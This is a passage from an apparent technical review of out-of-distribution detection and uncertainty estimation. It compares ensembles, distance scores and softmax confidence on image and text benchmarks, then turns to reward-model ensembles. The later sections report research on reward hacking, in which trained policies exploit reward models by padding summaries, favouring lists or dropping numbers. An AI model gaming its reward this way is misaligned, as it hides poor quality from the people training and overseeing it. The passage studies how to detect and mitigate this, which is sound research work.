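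AUROC has a ceiling too. If the familiar images in SSB-hard score like any other familiar images, comparing them with the ID test set gives an AUROC of 0.5. A detector whose true AUROC is A would therefore have a measured value of

$$0.584A+0.416\times0.5$$

which cannot exceed 0.79. The real ceiling may be somewhat higher, because an object in the background can be harder to recognise than the main subject of an ordinary ImageNet photograph.

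These errors can distort the results of better classifiers more. In one example, a Vision Transformer recognised a pole beside an empty desert road with high confidence, so the test counted a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 did not recognise the pole and had low confidence, so the test counted a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar images from Species, the Vision Transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 with Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contaminated tests had therefore hidden part of the advantage of Mahalanobis distance over softmax confidence.

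Bitterwolf and colleagues individually checked all 5,879 images in their own collection, NINCO, which has 64 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also describes ImageNet-OOD, a manually checked collection of 31,807 images in 637 classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* averages results on NINCO with those on SSB-hard for near-OOD, and includes Textures in its far-OOD average. Its ImageNet AUROC values are therefore probably too low for all detectors.

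### Comparing the two families with softmax confidence

The main results in *OpenOOD v1.5* cover softmax confidence and neighbour distance but not deep ensembles. Quint followed the same test procedure on CIFAR-10 with a deep ensemble of five networks. The table gives AUROC values from both sources.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
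|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.911 | 0.946 | – | – | – | – |

Neighbour distance was better than softmax confidence on all three far-OOD tests. On near-OOD images it was better for CIFAR-10, equal for CIFAR-100 and clearly worse for ImageNet. The same pattern appears in the FPR95 values that Yahiaoui and colleagues obtained with these tests. On CIFAR-10 the differences are several times larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was less than 0.005. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, neighbour distance was again better on far-OOD images (0.932 against 0.901) and worse on near-OOD images (0.816 against 0.833).

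The deep ensemble had the highest AUROC on both CIFAR-10 tests, but part of its lead may come from better networks. The ensemble classified 96.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.1% for the single networks in *OpenOOD v1.5*. A neighbour search in the features of one of Quint's networks would have been a fairer comparison.

Ray (2026) ranks the two methods in the opposite order. For CIFAR-10, neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.897 over house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes and random noise, compared with 0.883 for a deep ensemble of five. However, Ray scored the ensemble by the variance between its members' predictions, a form of disagreement. Xia and Bouganis found that disagreement was much worse than the entropy of the averaged prediction at detecting new image classes, so Ray's result may reflect the choice of score more than the choice of method.

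*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a related idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The method samples many slight variations of one network's weights and measures how much the predictions change. The basic version was competitive with the methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* but did not beat the best of them. A second version, which analyses the changes further, had a higher far-OOD AUROC than all of them on both datasets.

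For ImageNet, the evidence on ensembles comes mainly from Xia and Bouganis's 200-class experiment, in which averaging five networks gave only a modest gain over using one. They used different test collections and networks from *OpenOOD v1.5*, so comparing the two sets of results can't establish whether an ensemble detects unfamiliar ImageNet images better than neighbour distance does.

No method was best on every dataset, and other detectors do better than all three in some of these tests. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it had an AUROC of 0.782 on near-OOD images and 0.957 on far-OOD ones. On CIFAR-10 its values were only 0.753 and 0.785, well below those of softmax confidence. It also did much worse with transformers.

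Changing how the network trains can matter as much as changing the detector. Training with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each image, raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822 for ASH and from 0.760 to 0.775 for softmax confidence.

*OpenOOD v1.5* lists neighbour search among methods that can take orders of magnitude longer than softmax confidence, but Sun and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown. Speed probably depends on the search software and hardware, so it needs measuring on the system that will run the search.

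### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores cannot fix the underlying problem. Uncertainty measures whether a classifier can decide between the known classes, and feature distance measures whether an input produces unusual features. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different source, and training a network only to separate the known classes does not require it to learn to distinguish sources.

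In a simple case of feature collapse, a network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. It was 95% accurate on the three known classes, but the features it produced for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, little better than chance.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the error a better distance score could remove by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. For several ImageNet networks, even this classifier could not fully separate familiar images from ImageNet-OOD. Its AUROC was still below 0.95 with features from the largest DINOv2 encoder. This limit applies only to linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might do better.

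Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that were best for detecting a particular OOD collection raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what unfamiliar inputs to expect.

A classifier can be uncertain about familiar images, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, scores based on the classifier's output had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

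Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles. As the training set grows, the data determine the weights more precisely, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks. With unlimited data it would disappear, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They illustrate this with a network that has a Bayesian last layer and distinguishes aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

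That experiment keeps the features fixed and varies only the last layer, where more data does lead to a single solution. Whole networks can fit unlimited data from the familiar classes and still differ on inputs unlike any of them, because the data do not determine their predictions there. Young's hidden coin is an example of uncertainty that no amount of the wrong data reduces. Ensemble members do not have to become too similar, though Kirsch's experiments with wider networks suggest that they may in practice.

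Some of the other evidence is also open to question. One of Li and colleagues' examples of overconfidence is the "striped" class from Textures, on which all the uncertainty scores were close to chance. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that images in this class often show zebras, so some of the confidence may be justified. Another example uses a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted more than 95% of the inputs from a second dataset, SNLI, as familiar. But SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so accepting an input is a mistake only if the model labels it wrongly.

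No detector can identify unfamiliar inputs in general without some assumption about what they look like. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based on the exact familiar distribution flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855, while one that flags only high values has an AUROC of 0.921. They conclude that a better model of the familiar data is not necessarily a better detector.

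But if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2, flagging large values would give an AUROC of 0.079, while the first detector's would still be 0.855. Distance from the familiar data is a reasonable choice when nobody knows where the unfamiliar inputs will be. It is an indirect measure, and tests can show how well it works for particular kinds of input.

Many users also want to know whether to rely on a prediction, rather than whether the input is familiar. For a doctor deciding whether to rely on a diagnosis, low confidence in an ambiguous scan is useful even if the scan is familiar. The objection is much stronger against a claim that a detector will catch any new class, because the network may never have learned the features that distinguish the new class from the known ones. In that case, a low distance or a confident ensemble is not evidence that the input is familiar.

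### Combining the scores

An ensemble and a neighbour search can miss different inputs, so using both may catch more. Their scores have different units, so adding the raw scores is meaningless. One solution is to convert each score to a percentile among held-out familiar inputs and average the two. If an input's entropy is higher than that of 96% of the familiar inputs and its neighbour distance is higher than that of 90%, its combined score is 93. This average is not itself a percentile, so it needs its own threshold, set on held-out data in the usual way.

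Averaging the two percentiles favours inputs that score high on both. An input at the 99th percentile for distance and the 40th for entropy averages only 69.5, although it may be an unfamiliar input that the networks classify confidently. Flagging an input when either score exceeds its threshold would catch it. To keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, each threshold can flag 2.5% of familiar inputs. Setting five detectors at 5% each would be a mistake, because together they could flag up to 25% of familiar inputs.

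Keeping the scores separate can also be useful. An input with a large distance might go to someone who can identify new classes, while one with a small distance but high entropy might go to an expert on the known classes. DDU uses density and entropy in this way.

The evidence for adding scores from the two families is mixed. Li and colleagues added normalised Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence. The sum did better than either score alone on Textures with some networks, but showed no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Adding them can't help with images whose features overlap completely with familiar ones, because both scores depend on those features. Yahiaoui and colleagues had more success on ImageNet when they weighted their box scores by the classifier's predicted probabilities.

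The evidence is better for averaging several networks before applying a detector. Fang and colleagues averaged the features or class scores of their DenseNet-121 networks, then calculated each detector's score from the averages. The table gives the FPR95 in percent.

| Detector | iNaturalist, one network | iNaturalist, four networks | Textures, one network | Textures, four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
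| Softmax confidence | 58.4 | 53.4 | 66.3 | 63.4 |
| Energy | 55.3 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.0 | 81.5 | 53.5 | 39.0 |
| RankFeat | 63.1 | 40.9 | 37.9 | 16.4 |

The detectors that use features improved most. Fang and colleagues suggest that features differ more between networks than class scores do, so averaging them combines more information. But Mahalanobis distance did no better on Places with four networks than with one.

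Averaging also made the results more consistent, with RankFeat's standard deviation on iNaturalist falling from 14.0 to 5.4 percentage points. But that drop exaggerates the benefit. Fang and colleagues had only five networks, so any two groups of four shared at least three and were bound to give similar results.

Size alone does not seem to explain the improvement. Three DenseNet-121 networks have about as many weights as one ResNet-50, but averaging their energy scores gave an FPR95 of 49.7% on iNaturalist, against 57.1% for the ResNet-50. The comparison is imperfect because the two designs differ in other ways. Also, a detector based on gradients did better with the single ResNet-50.

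Averaging logits also improved neighbour search when Raina and Schmah trained on small sets of MNIST digits. Averaging helped again on CIFAR-10, where they started from a pretrained network, but the largest averaged logit did better than any neighbour score.

### Choosing a method

A method that needs more computing resources is worth adding only if it outperforms softmax confidence on the inputs, and at the false-alarm rate, expected in use. The table lists suggested first choices for different situations.

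| Situation | What to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions need reliable probabilities, and conditions may change | Deep ensemble, recalibrated after averaging | Calibration on shifted data |
| Most failures are errors on known classes | Confidence of the averaged prediction, or of one network if computation is limited | Risk at the planned coverage |
| New inputs will look plainly different | Neighbour distance or scaled Mahalanobis distance | False alarms under harmless changes such as blur |
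| New classes will resemble known ones | Averaged energy or entropy, with neighbour distance as a second score | Whether detection is good enough to be useful at all |
| Familiar cases are often ambiguous | Ensemble disagreement, or a distance score | Comparison with softmax confidence |
| Few training examples and no pretraining | Neighbour distance between averaged logits | Results for several small training sets |
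| Training images come from one narrow domain | Frozen pretrained encoder with Mahalanobis distance to reject other domains | New classes within the domain, which it detects poorly |
| The network cannot be retrained | Neighbour distance on a sample of the training set | Rare classes that the sample may miss |
| Predictions must be fast and memory is short | Energy or scaled Mahalanobis distance | Speed on the actual hardware |
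| Many networks can run for each input | Average their features or class scores before applying a detector | Gain over the best single network |
| The training data are confidential | Confidence or a deep ensemble | Whether any stored features could reveal individual examples |

The last row reflects a privacy risk that accuracy tests do not measure. Neighbour methods have to store feature vectors of real training examples, and *OpenOOD v1.5* warns that this makes them vulnerable to privacy attacks. If the training data are patients' scans, this risk may rule out neighbour methods, however well they perform.

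## Use with language models and reward models

Researchers developed most of the methods above for networks that choose from a short, fixed list of classes and are small enough to train several times. A large language model has neither property. It continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. Developers pretrain it on a large collection of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want.

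Few people can afford to pretrain a second language model to add to an ensemble. Even for fine-tuning alone, full ensembles of large language models are too expensive for standard practice, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026). Members therefore usually start from the same pretrained weights and inherit the same errors. If the pretrained model gives the wrong date for a battle and the fine-tuning examples never mention that battle, all the members will probably give the same wrong date.

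Language models' outputs are also harder to compare than those of CIFAR-10 classifiers, which all assign probabilities to the same ten classes, because two language models can express the same answer in different words. It is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar to a language model. Anyone can list a CIFAR-10 classifier's training images, but pretraining text covers so many subjects that few questions fall clearly outside it. Even when the text covers a subject well, a question on that subject can require a fact that isn't in the text.

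### Ensembles of adapters

The usual substitute for a full ensemble is a set of low-rank adapters (LoRA) on one frozen model. If W₀ is a weight matrix of the pretrained model, member k uses

$$W_k = W_0 + B_kA_k$$

where B_k is tall and narrow and A_k is short and wide. Training changes only these two. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, meaning that B_k has 8 columns and A_k has 8 rows, an adapter adds 65,536 weights, or 0.4%. Five adapters add about 2%. The saving is in storage and training memory, because the program still has to run the text through the model once per member.

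In the usual set-up B_k starts at zero, so all members begin as the same function, unlike the members of a deep ensemble. How different the adapters become depends on the training settings. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses five adapters that differ only in their random seeds, with a learning rate of 0.00002. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses learning rates 5 to 25 times as high and deliberately makes its five adapters different, to see how much the answers depend on choices that the data don't determine. The adapters change different layers, have ranks from 4 to 16, and each train on their own bootstrap sample of the data.

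Bootstrap samples made deep ensembles worse, but they may suit adapters better, since adapters all start from the same function and need something else to make them differ. The *Credal* experiments can't settle this because they include no ensemble that varies only the seed or only the sample, a limitation noted in the paper. *Soft Specialists* (2026) instead trains the adapters together so that they interact.

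Ensembles of adapters are sometimes called deep ensembles. The "Deep Ensemble" baseline in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), for example, is an average of separately fine-tuned adapters. This matters because Gillis and Trappenberg associate the strongest uncertainty estimates with members that are complete, separately trained networks. Kirsch found that disagreement between members shrinks in wide image classifiers. If this also happens in language models, adapters on a very large model may disagree even less.

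### Disagreement about tokens and about answers

One way to compare ensemble members is to give them all the same text and measure how much they disagree about each next token, as with a classifier whose classes are the whole vocabulary. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) applies this method to adapters that write code. Most tokens in code are brackets, indentation and keywords, on which the adapters trivially agree. The paper cites work by He and colleagues, whose method paused at high-entropy tokens and did so at only 4% to 12% of positions across eight models.

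Averaging an ensemble's disagreement over all token positions can hide the few that matter. Suppose the disagreement on a 200-token program is 0.3 nats at ten positions and zero elsewhere, for an average of 0.015. A 20-token program with 0.2 nats at two positions averages 0.02 and so looks more doubtful, although its total disagreement is only 0.4 nats, compared with 3.0 for the longer program. Summing the values instead would penalise long answers. Token scores also count differences in wording, such as "car" and "automobile", as disagreement.

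Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. To calculate it, one collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy of the groups' shares. If four of five answers mean "Paris" and one means "Lyon", the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50 nats.

Semantic entropy measures different kinds of uncertainty depending on where the answers come from. It usually uses repeated random samples from one model, which makes it the counterpart of a single classifier's entropy, not of ensemble disagreement. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* calculates it from five samples from one model to measure what it calls decoding uncertainty. To measure uncertainty about knowledge, it uses one answer from each of five adapters, generated by always taking the most probable next token.

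A model asked for a prime number below 20 might answer 3, 7, 11, 13 and 17 in five samples. The semantic entropy is 1.61 nats, the maximum for five samples, although every answer is right. Five adapters asked for the year of an event might each give one answer consistently, with three answering 1912 and two answering 1915. The entropy is zero across samples from any one adapter, but 0.67 nats across all five adapters. If all five inherited the same wrong year from the base model, both entropies are zero.

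Taking only one answer from each adapter discards the adapter's probabilities. An adapter that gives two answers 51% and 49% counts as a full vote for the first, so tiny differences between adapters can look like conflicting knowledge. Five answers can form groups in only seven combinations of sizes, from all alike to all different, so the score can take only seven values and many questions tie when ranked.

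Comparing models from different developers gives more variety. Such models usually divide text into different tokens, so one has to compare their answers rather than their token probabilities. Their pretraining text overlaps, so they can still share a popular misconception. Disagreement also reveals little about whether the stronger model is right when the other is much less accurate. If one model is right on 95% of questions and another on 70%, they must disagree on at least 25%, and most of those disagreements will be mistakes by the weaker model.

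### A small ensemble for classifying text

Fine-tuning a language model as a classifier removes the problem of comparing sequences. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) did this in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library for uncertainty estimation. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model that is small by current standards, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. To save computation, their "deep ensemble" consists of three classifiers with different random seeds on one shared BERT, so it is closer to a last-layer ensemble. The OOD inputs were opinions from other domains (near-OOD) and texts from different tasks (far-OOD), and the table gives the average over both kinds.

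| Method | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 92.6% | 0.27 | 0.702 | 70.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.6% | 0.31 | 0.722 | 67.4% |
| Three classifiers | 93.0% | 0.24 | 0.748 | 62.7% |

The three classifiers detected unfamiliar text best, but still accepted 63% of it. The gain in accuracy is about four of the 872 test reviews, so it could easily be due to chance. Averaging near-OOD and far-OOD results also hides an important difference, because the classifier may label the near-OOD opinions correctly, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test on film reviews.

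### How training exploits a reward model

Disagreement has a more direct use in training language models. A reward model is a network that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other, and it converts its scores r into the probability of that preference:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

where x is the question. Scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance that a person would prefer the first answer.

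Developers use these scores to improve another language model, called the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence usually keeps the policy close to where it started.

Both procedures search for high scores, and some high scores are mistakes. Suppose 1 in 100 of the policy's answers is a poor one that the reward model scores 4, while good answers never score above 3. If the system returns the highest-scoring of n answers, it returns a poor one about 10% of the time with n = 10 and 63% of the time with n = 100. The reward model is the same in both cases and may be accurate on ordinary pairs, but the search favours answers that it overrates. When the measured reward keeps rising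 while real quality falls, researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two ways to make an ensemble of k reward models cautious. One takes the lowest score,

$$R_{\min} = \min_i R_i$$

and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$R_{\text{pen}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2$$

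The table applies them to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Poor, overrated by one member | 4.0, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| Poor, overrated by all members | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Of the first two answers, both the first reward model alone and the mean would choose the poor one, while both cautious rules would choose the good one. None of the rules rejects the third answer, because all the members make the same mistake.

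The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one set of reward models may be far too large or small for another. Subtracting the standard deviation avoids this.

The preference formula uses only differences between scores. A member that scores two answers 11 and 10 therefore expresses the same preference as one that scores them 1 and 0, but the variance between the two members is large. Taking the minimum would use only the second member's scores and ignore the first's. To keep all members' scores centred near zero, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty during training on the squared sum of each pair's scores.

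### What ensembles of reward models achieve

Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with an existing reward model of 7 billion weights, the "gold" model. They trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, which let them measure exactly when quality, as measured by the gold model, began to fall. The ensemble's five members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random initialisation of the output layer and in data order. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.

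In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Overoptimisation did not occur with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did occur with the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. With noisy labels, disagreement between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean reward, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the variance penalty keeps the policy away from answers that only some members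 overrate, as intended. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble noticeably improved results, but a fifth added little.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, which hardly anyone can afford to do. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare ensembles whose members differ in pretraining with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning.

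On familiar data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest were right on 71.4% of pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. When one model chose an answer, models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it, while models from other runs scored it much lower. This pattern persisted in larger models.

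In a test of best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, a larger reward model judged the chosen summary better than the original policy's in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when the choice came from an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% when it came from an ensemble with different pretraining. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, as a judge. In its ratings, the ensemble with different pretraining was again better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on an assistant's replies. Single reward models did worse on both tasks.

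After reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 also detected more reward hacking than the judge with the same training data. This is evidence for comparing models that have learned from different sources. The experiment doesn't show which difference in pretraining matters most, because the runs differed in both their starting weights and their sample of the text.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining did not end reward hacking. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied twice as much from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes.

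Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves the policy to regions far from the preference data, where all ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way. A variance penalty may help little there. As an invented example, suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, and three members learn to add 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011 points per extra word. At 500 extra words they add 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5 points. The variance is 0.17, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty subtracts only 0.08 from a mean gain of 5. The penalized reward would keep rising until the summary had 15,000 extra words.

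The two studies also differ on the best rule for combining scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it and that the minimum was worse, although the differences were small. Coste and colleagues found that the mean failed only when they reversed labels at random. Different members may fit different random errors, which a cautious rule such as the minimum can correct, but no such rule can correct a bias that runs through all the preference data.

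### Cheaper reward ensembles

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three linear output layers on one reward model of 1.3 billion weights. It reports that this design counters the fall in quality seen with a single reward model, as measured by a gold model of 6.7 billion weights. It uses three ensemble members on the grounds that earlier work found no gain from four or five, although Coste and colleagues report a gain from increasing the number from three to four.

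*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four designs: an ensemble of small output networks on a frozen language model, an ensemble of adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, and a single linear output layer with a Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty. Each design assigns an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which define a range from r − βu to r + βu. The model counts as confident about a pair of answers when their ranges don't overlap.

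The study ranks designs by how selectively they are confident. If T pairs are right and F wrong, and the model is confident about C_T of the right ones and C_F of the wrong ones, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}$$

If 800 of 1,000 pairs are right, a model that is confident about 500 of the right pairs and 20 of the wrong ones scores 0.54. A model that is confident about every pair scores 0.40, and one that is never confident scores zero.

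No design scored highest in every setting, and the starting model mattered more than the method for estimating uncertainty. The designs that leave the language model frozen did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features. The Bayesian layer had the highest score in most settings but scored lower than the small output networks on one of the three training sets.

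*RewardUQ* tests these designs on a fixed set of answer pairs, not during reinforcement learning. The ranking may therefore help in choosing which pairs people should label next, but it doesn't show which design's errors are hardest for a policy to exploit during training.

### Distances between hidden states

A distance score needs no second model, but using one on text requires choosing a feature vector and a reference set. The feature vector is usually a hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer computes for one token. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text, so it is a natural choice, though one can also average the states of all the tokens. A state taken at the end of the question reflects only the question, while one taken at the end of the answer reflects both.

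The pretraining text is too large and varied to serve as the reference set, so the fine-tuning data or a sample of the questions the system is meant to handle is more useful. If a bank compares new questions with 10,000 past ones from its customers, a chemistry question should lie far from all of them. The language model may still answer it correctly, because its pretraining covered chemistry. The distance shows whether a question is within the system's intended scope, not whether the answer is right.

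False statements are even harder to detect. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differs from a true sentence by one word, so its hidden state may be just as close to those of ordinary text. A neighbour method needs reference statements labelled true or false. It can then compare a new statement's distance to each group, as the trust score does.

Using nearest neighbours to judge whether a statement is true works only if the hidden states represent truth in a similar way across subjects. If most of the false examples concern geography and most of the true ones biology, a statement's nearest neighbours will reflect its subject rather than whether it is true. A fair test therefore has to use subjects that are absent from the reference set, and include common misconceptions as well as obvious nonsense.

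The Bayesian output layer in *RewardUQ* is also a kind of distance score. If z is the hidden-state vector for a question and answer, its uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^{\top}+\lambda I$$

where z⁺ and z⁻ belong to the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, and here λ sets the strength of the prior. The formula resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but it measures from zero instead of from a class average, and a feature counts for more if it differed little between the answers in the training pairs.

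Features that describe only the question cancel out in z⁺ − z⁻, so H contains little information about them. They can still make each answer's u large. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, and two answers to the same question have features (5, 1) and (5, 0). Each has an uncertainty of about 5, so their ranges may overlap widely. But the answers differ only in the second feature, and applying the same formula to their difference gives an uncertainty of 0.1. The uncertainty of the difference is therefore the better measure for choosing between answers to the same question.

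Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that account for distance from the preference data, because their ensembles failed far from it. The Bayesian layer does this, but it could still fail to penalise the overlong summaries enough. If one feature measures length, both the reward and the uncertainty rise in proportion to it. When each extra word adds more reward than uncertainty penalty, the reward after the penalty keeps rising as the summary gets longer.
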